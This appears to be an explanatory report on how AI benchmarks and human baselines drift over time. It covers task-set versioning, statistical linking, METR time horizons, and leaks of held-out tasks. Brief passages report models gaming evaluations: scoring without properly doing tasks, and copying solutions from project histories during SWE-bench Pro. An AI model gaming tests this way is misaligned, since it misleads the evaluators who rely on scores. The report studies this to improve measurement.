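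### Periodic tests without AI

Researchers can check how far a baseline has aged by giving some of its tasks to new people every year or two. These participants should have similar experience to the original baseliners and get the same instructions, tools and pay. Screen recordings or restricted laptops can help prevent them from using AI. It should be easier to recruit people for a test of an hour or two than for METR's trials.

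If unaided people now take 12 hours on tasks that used to take 10, researchers should publish the new times beside the main series and keep using the original times in the series itself. Switching to the new times would raise every model's time horizon by 20% without any change in the models.

Small changes are hard to detect. Suppose that times for the same task typically vary between engineers by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, as assumed earlier. Researchers would need about 160 independent attempts in the original data and another 160 in the check to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in time at the 5% significance level. With one-hour tasks at $150 an hour, each check would cost about $24,000. A check with 20 people could reveal a large drop in unaided skill, but not a gradual decline.

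Establishing the cause of a change is even harder. As Heydari points out, testing people without AI shows what they can do after a history of using it, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. Without AI, they might have practised different things. To attribute a decline to AI, researchers would need a similar group who had not used it over the same period, and such a group is now hard to find among programmers. Even without such a group, a check can show whether the old times still describe people today.

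Retesting the same people would remove differences between individuals, but researchers would need two sets of similar tasks, with half the people taking each set first.

### What to record

Many published baselines would be difficult to check in this way. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They provide a checklist that covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. The problems described above suggest what someone reusing one years later would need to know:

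- **The people:** how researchers recruited them, their experience in the field, how well they already knew the project, and how much they had been using AI.
- **The conditions:** the date of each attempt, the instructions, the pay, any time limit, and which tools people could use. "No AI" should specify whether it excludes autocomplete and AI-written search results, and how researchers checked.
- **Every attempt:** failed and abandoned ones too, with the time spent on each, so that others can test what happens when they count them.
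- **The source of each time:** whether it was measured or estimated, when and by whom. METR's public data distinguish the two, as Barry notes, which lets outsiders see how much a result depends on guesses.
- **The task itself:** a frozen copy of the files, software and scoring rules, so that new people can attempt exactly the same thing.

Researchers should also label every published attempt with an anonymous code for the baseliner. Others could then compare people who worked on the same tasks, estimate each person's general speed, and correct for any tendency to give the hardest tasks to the best people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for this bias, because it is the only one in the reanalysis that could change the doubling time.

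## Linking one version of a task set to the next

A frozen human baseline is measured on a particular set of tasks, and those tasks become outdated too. If researchers never change them, the best models eventually solve nearly all of them, and researchers can no longer use the scores to distinguish good models from better ones. The tasks also become less representative of current work, as happened with building React components by hand. But if researchers do change the tasks, the old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. A fall in the best score from 70% to 55% could mean that models got worse or that the new tasks were harder.

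School test designers have faced this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. Zwick (1992) calls it a basic dilemma of the US national assessment, which has to measure changes in performance while keeping up with advances in the curriculum and in testing. Test designers usually freeze each version of a test, then use statistics to put the versions on one scale.

### What to freeze in each version

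A task-set version is a numbered, frozen edition of a benchmark's tasks, scoring rules and baselines. Keeping the task files unchanged isn't enough, because researchers can change the results in other ways:

- A new scoring script may reject answers that the old one accepted. People affect scoring too. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model got the points without properly doing the task, and they rescore those runs. If they get better at spotting them, newer models' scores will fall relative to older ones.
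- A longer time limit, or a higher limit on how much text a model may produce, gives it more chances to correct its mistakes.
- One extra sentence in the instructions can give away the right approach.
- New human times change every time horizon that depends on them, even if nobody runs an AI again.
- The same is true of a new analysis, such as METR's modelling correction of March 2026.

Researchers will still find mistakes in tasks they have frozen. They should correct these mistakes in a new numbered version and keep the old version runnable, because an unannounced correction looks like a change in the models. METR's time horizon page lists its two earlier versions separately and has a dated log of changes, including the March correction.

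Before retiring the old version of a task set, researchers should run the same models on both versions with the same software. If a model scores 62% on the old version and 48% on the new one, the 14-point difference comes from the change in tasks, apart from chance. They have to do this while the old models are still available. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

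### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of US pupils since around 1970. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, January 1988) reported that officials had delayed the 1986 reading results by at least four months because they could not explain them. Scores had dropped steeply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) found that 13-year-olds had improved slightly over the same period, which would be odd if reading had got worse across the country.

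The test had changed between the two years. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of who counted as a given age, a move from three testing periods in the school year to one in spring, and the inclusion of four subjects. In June 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that an expert panel blamed the declines on the changes in design and administration. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, objected that the declines were real. The scores alone could not resolve the disagreement, because both the pupils and the test had changed.

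NAEP mostly explained the apparent collapse in the 1986 scores by running a bridge study. In 1988 it gave the 1984 and 1986 forms of the test to similar groups of pupils at the same time. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presents the analysis. According to Education Week (1990), the analysis found that scores fell only slightly between 1984 and 1986, then recovered in 1988. The apparent collapse probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Even so, the results were "not fully understood", and officials again decided not to report the 1986 scores. A bridge study can therefore show that a test has changed without making the affected results usable.

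The analysis ended with the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that new questions count towards the long-term trend only after NAEP has used them in two consecutive assessments. NAEP's *Context Effects*, part of its technical documentation, warns that moving questions around or altering the time pressure can add unacceptably large errors when measuring small changes.

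NAEP now runs two series. The long-term trend series allows comparisons back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics, while the main assessment changes with what schools teach and has trends only from the early 1990s. The two use different scales, and their trends differ slightly over the years they share. When NAEP modernised the long-term series in 2004, it ran another bridge study, in which some pupils took the old format and others took the new one.

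AI researchers have some advantages over school testers. A model normally starts each task in a fresh session, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter. The same snapshot (a fixed copy of a model and its configuration) can also take both versions without getting tired or remembering the answers. But the tools and instructions around a task can change as much as the context did in NAEP's 1986 test. Benchmark designers could copy NAEP by keeping a small frozen series beside a larger one that follows current work.

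### Putting two versions on one scale

Linking is the statistical step that puts scores from different versions on one scale. It often relies on anchor tasks, which researchers keep unchanged in both versions for this purpose. The standard method in educational testing is item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common form,

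P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d))).

P is the probability that a system completes a task, θ is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If a is 1, a system succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, and 88% of the time when it is two units above.

The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same. If researchers analyse two versions separately, each version gets its own zero, and the anchors show how far apart the zeros are. In this invented example, a is 1 throughout:

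| Anchor task | Difficulty in version 1 | Difficulty in version 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

The anchors have lower difficulty values in version 2 because the other tasks there are harder and zero is set at the average difficulty of each version's tasks. To convert version 2 figures to the version 1 scale, researchers add 1.5. Suppose the best old model had an ability of 1.0 on version 1 and the best new model has 1.2 on version 2. The new model seems only 0.2 better until its ability is converted to 2.7 on the version 1 scale, a gain of 1.7. On a task with a version 1 difficulty of 1.0, the old model would succeed 50% of the time and the new one 85%.

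The two scales may also differ in the size of their units. Researchers then convert with

θ₁ = Aθ₂ + B,

where A is the spread (standard deviation) of the anchors' difficulties in version 1 divided by their spread in version 2, and B is whatever shift makes the averages match. Here A is about 1.03, close enough to 1 to ignore. An error in B moves every later model up or down by the same amount, so it creates a false jump where the versions meet. An error in A changes the measured speed of progress for as long as researchers use the new version.

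A link's precision depends on how many anchors it uses and how much the gaps vary between them. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8, four anchors give a standard error of 0.4 and a hundred give 0.08. Anchors also have to be difficult enough for the new models and easy enough for the old ones, since a task that every new model solves is little help in measuring how good those models are. When models improve quickly, few tasks suit both the first and the latest of them, so researchers have to link version 1 to version 2, then 2 to 3, and so on. Four links with independent standard errors of 0.2 have a combined standard error of 0.4, but if every link is 0.2 too high, the total error is 0.8.

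### Anchors that become easier

An anchor only works if its difficulty stays the same. Suppose anchor D is to write a program, and the hardest part is reading a damaged file. Between the two versions, someone releases a free library that repairs such files, and engineers add it to the scaffold. D's difficulty in version 2 is then −1.5 instead of 0.5, which raises its gap to 3.5 and the average gap from 1.5 to 2.0.

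Researchers would therefore add 2.0 to every version 2 figure. The new model would appear to have gained 2.2 units rather than 1.7, and every other model measured on version 2 would also look 0.5 units better, even on tasks that don't involve damaged files. With 100 anchors, the same change in D would have moved the link by only 0.02.

Listing the gaps separately makes this kind of drift easy to see, because D's gap is 3.5 while the others are between 1.4 and 1.6. Researchers can remove D and return to a gap of 1.5, or use the median, which rises only to 1.55. In real data the gaps vary more, so researchers should compare each deviation with its standard error and decide beforehand how large a deviation justifies dropping an anchor.

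But comparing anchors only reveals those that have changed more than the rest. If engineers learn to write better scaffolds and every anchor becomes two units easier, all the gaps will agree and the link will overstate the models' ability by two units. *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time* argues similarly that drift in a school test's standard is hard to detect from the test's own scores, but detectable by comparison with a test that hasn't drifted. It notes that gains on high-stakes US state tests often failed to show up on NAEP.

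With AI, researchers can also rerun an old snapshot. Take the old model, with an ability of 1.0, and give it anchor D with the old tools and then with the new ones:

| Old model's success on anchor D | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| The tools made the task easier | 27% | 73% |
| Only newer models find it easier | 27% | 27% |

A rise from 27% to 73% is exactly two units, so the new tools would explain the whole change. Researchers would need about 15 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference, and METR normally does six runs per task. In a trial with people, researchers can give some new participants the old model for the same purpose.

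If the old model still succeeds only 27% of the time with the new tools, the gain comes from the newer models themselves. They may have learned a useful skill, been trained narrowly on tasks like D, or seen the answer. A leaked answer is a good reason to drop the anchor. But researchers shouldn't drop it automatically, because new skills are part of the capability trend, and removing every task on which models have improved unusually fast would understate progress.

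### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks have no tasks in common, so anchor tasks cannot link them. But they are often run on the same models, and a model's scores on two benchmarks show which one is harder. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses this overlap to combine many benchmarks into a single scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind the index. It uses the same S-shaped curve as before, with a whole benchmark in place of each task:

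score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and an old model scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. The harder benchmark is two units more difficult. If a new model is run only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%, it is one unit above that benchmark, three above the easier one, and two above the old model. Researchers can therefore compare the models on the easier benchmark without running the new one on it.

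Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models provide little overlap. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

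The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume the steady rise in capability. The capability scores also agreed well with METR's time horizons. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). On that line, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons doubling about every four months.

But the equation gives each benchmark a single, fixed difficulty. If engineers learn to write better scaffolds for a benchmark, or companies start training for it, the newest models score higher and the index counts the whole increase as capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on the prompt, the scaffold and computing power, and that the outside results they collected generally didn't use the same scaffold for every model. The overlap between models links the benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether people changed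 how they ran the tests.

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If someone splits one benchmark into two similar halves, its influence on the index roughly doubles, although no questions have changed. Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so its scores sit on the flat part of the curve, which probably makes the benchmark look harder than it is. A single number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. The fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models on a test of locating images.

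Every new fit can change old scores, so an index needs version numbers just as a task set does. In 2026 Epoch AI moved to a new statistical method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Anyone extending an older series should recalculate it with the new method rather than add new points to the old ones.

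### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

METR's time horizon has a kind of built-in link between versions. Nguyen and Fithian treat it as an item-response model in which the time a task takes a human stands in for its difficulty. A new task with a known human time can therefore be placed on the scale without anchors. This assumes that a four-hour task in the new version is about as hard for AI as a four-hour task in the old one.

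METR (2026) tested that assumption in practice when it replaced its original suite, TH1.0, with TH1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. This left 102 of the original tasks unchanged, enough to serve as anchors. Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those had measured human times, down from six.

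The new version changed the horizons of the same models by very different amounts:

| Model | TH1.0 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor can turn the old figures into the new ones, because the weaker models' horizons fell and the stronger models' rose. The new version therefore stretches the scale, as an A greater than 1 does in the conversion formula. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on TH1.0 and about 91 times on TH1.1. GPT-4's horizon may have fallen partly because difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so a small change in measured ability moves the horizon a lot.

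Between the two versions of the task set, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about 26% faster. Its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models themselves had not changed, although METR fitted the two trends to somewhat different sets of them. The shift is larger than the effect ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found from uncertainty in the human times.

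METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. It says this is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that improving the suite justifies a slight change in what it measures.

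The doubling time for the whole period from 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it joined their TH1.0 horizons to the TH1.1 horizons of later models. If those three models would also have scored lower on the new suite, as GPT-4 did, the joined series starts too high and understates growth.

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. Fortunately, it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. The horizons are again in minutes:

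| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks added 22 minutes to o3's horizon under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect subtracted 16 minutes on the old tasks but added 3 on the new ones. As with models and prompts, the effect of each change depends on the other. The confidence intervals are wide, but GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often on the old tasks under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. METR needed the side-by-side runs to conclude that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in horizons.

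### TH2 and MCI

By May 2026, TH1.1 had also become too easy for the best models. The next version, TH2, appeared in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

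Tasks like these make the suite more relevant to real research, but they weaken the link to earlier versions. A script can score a program the same way every year, but METR's staff, who judge whether an evaluation is useful, may become harder to impress as they see better work from AI. To keep such scores comparable, researchers could save some old answers and mix them with the new ones in each round. If judges who once gave a set of answers 6 out of 10 now give it 5, their standards have probably risen.

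Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the update. TH1.1's doubling time was 4.3 months measured since 2023 and 2.9 months measured since 2024, so whether the new version shows faster or slower growth than the old one depends on which years each trend covers. A fair comparison would use the same models and the same starting date for both.

The update also introduces a second statistical model, MCI, alongside the time horizon and describes its method in a separate appendix. Comparing two measures of the same runs helps show which conclusions depend on the analysis. A second measure cannot replace running older AI models on the new tasks, because no statistical model can distinguish a harder task set from a weaker group of AI models if the two versions share neither tasks nor AI models.

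### How fast is progress at Anthropic accelerating?

Small errors in linking matter most when researchers ask whether progress is speeding up, because acceleration is a ratio of two slopes. Suppose an index rises 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, so the acceleration is 2.0. If newer benchmarks place all the later models 3 points too high, the second year's true rise is 17 points and the true acceleration is 1.7. If instead the units of the later scale are 20% too small, the second year's progress looks 25% larger than it was, and the true acceleration is 1.6.

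METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team worked on it for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. The team had access to internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

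Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. At 1.1, a year's worth of progress at the earlier rate now takes about 11 months, and at 2.9 it takes about four. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, but that estimate partly measures progress outside Anthropic, which could speed up less than progress at Anthropic.

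Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Adding them also makes it less plausible that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, which one could argue from public models alone. But internal models need careful dating, because if researchers date older models by their public release and newer ones by when staff first used them, the gap between the two will look shorter than it was.

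The reference period also affects the answer. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Ho and colleagues had found a break in the trend around April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. If METR's reference period had included slower years before the break, the recent acceleration would probably have looked larger.

Tests for such breaks also give false alarms. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a related problem with time horizons. Several differently shaped trends fitted METR's data about equally well but led to very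 different forecasts.

Even a perfect link between versions would not settle which units to measure progress in. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of AI progress require a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. For example, a horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years is accelerating if measured in hours but steady if measured in doublings. This is a serious objection to any single number for acceleration, but it has less force when several differently built measures speed up at about the same time, as Epoch AI found around the release of reasoning models in 2024. However, those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so they may share the same bias.

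METR estimated overall that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in the reference period, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Some speedup therefore seems likely, but its size is much less certain. METR also used evidence beyond the benchmarks, most of which Anthropic redacted, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders cannot rerun the full analysis with one benchmark or one model left out, the most direct way to find out which choices produce estimates of 1.1 and which produce 2.9.

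## Tasks kept hidden from models and from people

Linking depends on tasks staying equally hard, but a task gets easier for models or people that have seen it before. Researchers keep held-out tasks secret from model developers, tool builders and participants until the tasks are used.

A model can learn the answer to a task from its training data and do better on that task without doing better on new ones like it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that models train on so much of the web that evaluators neither know nor control what is in the training data.

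Tool builders can tune prompts and scaffolds to tasks they know. SWE-bench, for example, tests models on fixing real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. An engineer who adds tips on running those projects' tests will raise the score, but the tips won't help on other projects. According to *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), engineers often develop scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench and may unintentionally overfit them to it.

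In trials with people, participants may remember a task from last year or hear from a colleague how to solve it. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried most about participants sharing solutions in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces.

Tuning a scaffold and remembering a task change how people use a model, not the model itself. They can look like AI progress because people learn more about a fixed set of tasks over the same years in which models improve.

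### Three designs

The simplest design is to keep the tasks permanently private. Researchers write new tasks, check that people can solve them, run every model themselves and publish only the scores. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, works roughly like this. However, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that such problems may still end up in training data over time.

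A second design replaces tasks faster than they can leak. Badertdinov and colleagues built SWE-rebench this way:

1. They collected about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to reported problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and filtered them down to about 153,400.
2. A language model worked out how to install each project.
3. They kept a task only if at least one of its tests failed before the original fix and all such tests passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, from which they chose 294 for the first benchmark.
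4. They compare each task's date with each model's release date, and flag results that include tasks older than the model.

The third design is a sealed reserve. Researchers write, say, 500 tasks at once and randomly divide them into a public set of 100 and four sealed sets of 100. Every year or two they open one sealed set, run current models and an archived older model on it, and then retire it. Random division makes the sets equally hard apart from chance. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of tasks solved in 2026:

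| | Public set | Newly opened set |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 50 | 50 |
| 2026 model | 75 | 64 |

The older model does equally well on the public and hidden sets, which suggests that they are still equally hard. The newer model gains 25 points on the public set but only 14 on the hidden one, so the other 11 probably come from leaks or tuning.

The tasks in a sealed reserve have to be original. If researchers seal a real bug report, the project's programmers may publish the fix a week later. A reserve also becomes outdated, as any task set does.

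### Reading the gap

Let P be the score on the public tasks, H the score on the hidden ones, and G = P − H the gap between them. The change in the public score is then

ΔP = ΔH + ΔG.

If the two sets are equally hard, ΔH is the part of the progress that carries over to unseen tasks, and ΔG is the part that doesn't. In each invented series below, the public score rises from 50 to 70.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in hidden score |
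|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public score | 50 | 60 | 70 | |
| Hidden score, constant gap | 45 | 55 | 65 | 20 |
| Hidden score, growing gap | 48 | 52 | 55 | 7 |
| Hidden score, closing gap | 40 | 54 | 68 | 28 |

With a constant gap, every public score is 5 points too high but the trend is right. With a growing gap, 13 of the 20 points of apparent progress don't carry over to new tasks. A closing gap is harder to interpret. Developers may have removed the public tasks from their training data, in which case the public score understates progress, or the hidden tasks may have leaked too. Opening a sealed set would help distinguish these cases. If models also score about 68 on it, the progress is real, but if they score 55, the hidden tasks have probably leaked.

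All of this assumes that the public and hidden sets are equally hard. Suppose instead that the hidden tasks are one unit harder on the item-response scale used for linking, and that nothing has leaked. As models improve, their public scores rise from 12% to 62% and then 95%, while their hidden scores rise from 5% to 38% and then 88%. The gap grows from 7 points to about 24 and then shrinks back to 7, without any leak.

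A precise estimate of the gap between hidden and public scores also requires many tasks. With 100 hidden and 500 public tasks and scores near 60%, the gap's 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

To separate leaks into training data from the tuning of tools, researchers can run the same model with a plain scaffold and with a tuned one:

| | Public tasks | Hidden tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
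| Plain scaffold | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Tuned scaffold | 70 | 56 | 14 |

The 5-point gap with the plain scaffold probably comes from the training data. Tuning the scaffold adds 15 points on the public tasks but only 6 on the hidden ones, so about 9 points come from fitting it to known tasks. The other 6 come from a real improvement in the tools, not the model.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether models had memorised GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Scale AI had people write a hidden set of 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The researchers took unusual care to make the two sets comparable, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded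 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models had almost no gap, but they may still have seen GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not the old ones were in their training data. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8k from the training data for that model alone.

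GSM1k is no longer useful for tracking progress. Scale AI stopped updating the GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025, and the best score on Scale AI's *Math* page is 96.6%. The researchers had promised to release the problems by June 2025, and the test set is now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k*.

### SWE-rebench

Badertdinov and colleagues ran several models on both SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked, and on their own tasks from March and April 2025. They used the same simple scaffold for every model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

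| | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December release | 35.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March release | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 |

The gaps alone don't show that anything leaked, because nobody matched the two sets in difficulty. If the fresh tasks were 0.6 logits harder, a model that solved 11% of the public tasks would lose about 5 points on them, and one that solved 40% would lose about 13.

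The two DeepSeek releases are more informative. The later one gained 4.5 points on the public tasks and nothing on the fresh ones. If the two sets differed only by a fixed amount in difficulty, it would have gained 3 or 4 points on the fresh tasks too. Leaks could plausibly explain the result, but the evidence is only one pair of models on two months of tasks.

SWE-rebench was still running in 2026. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes 860 tasks, with more added every month. The benchmark is better at comparing models within one period than at measuring change between periods. The spring 2026 leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) used only 57 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 65.3% of them, with a published standard error of 0.66 points, which covers only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The selection of tasks adds a standard error of about 6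 points, so a change of 10 points from one period to the next could easily be chance.

The maintainers also changed the rules in February 2026. They removed the worked demonstration from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit, and began telling models the names of functions that some tests require. These changes are sensible, but the last two probably raise scores. The leaderboard shows no results for many older models on the new tasks, so a reader can't tell how much of a rise in scores comes from the new rules.

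### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure in announcements of new models. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not reliably solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct fixes. Second, when prompted by GPT-5, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

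The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that has seen the answer passes, while a better programmer may fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, that is 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Older models may have solved some of these tasks too, so the tasks don't necessarily explain that rise, but leaks on this scale could hide half a year of progress or be mistaken for it.

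OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead and withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers who reviewed the tasks put the share at 34%, including 9% whose main problem was overly lenient tests. That leaves about a quarter of the tasks with misleading descriptions or unstated requirements. It should have been hard for a model relying only on the descriptions to score much above 75%, so some models may have had prior knowledge of what the tests required or guessed it.

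A model can also look up answers during the test, even if the tasks were kept out of its training data. The organisation Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Rotating participants

In a trial with people, researchers can rotate the tasks so that nobody does the same one twice:

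| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Task A | Task B | Task C |
| Group 2 | Task B | Task C | Task A |
| Group 3 | Task C | Task A | Task B |

Every wave includes all three tasks, so an especially hard task doesn't distort the trend. But people in Group 1 may hear about Task B from Group 2 before they do it themselves. Returning participants also get used to being tested. Recruiting new people for every wave avoids this second problem, although specialised fields may not have enough new participants.

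Researchers can check whether methods are spreading by giving some newcomers an old task and others a sealed task of equal difficulty, all with the same model. If newcomers average 66 on the old task and 60 on the sealed one, about 6 points come from what people have heard about the old task. If scores vary as much as assumed earlier for live trials, detecting a 6-point difference would take about 98 people per group.

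Participants also expose tasks to AI companies by pasting them into the companies' models. Researchers should use accounts whose data the company has agreed not to train on, and clear any saved history before the next session.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check hidden tasks. SWE-bench Pro's main set is public, so *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* could audit it independently, and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published score, including those on internal benchmarks, should come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed and how they limited leaks. For hidden tasks, researchers could let independent auditors inspect the whole set, publish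 a small sample and commit to a release date for the rest, as Zhang and colleagues did.

A hidden benchmark is also weaker evidence about a developer who has access to it. Even if the developer never trains on the tasks, its engineers can read them and adjust their tools. A team that sees only its scores can still inflate its result by submitting many versions and keeping the best. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of a scaffold, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will typically score 5 or 6 points above the average. Benchmark operators should therefore limit how often each team can submit.

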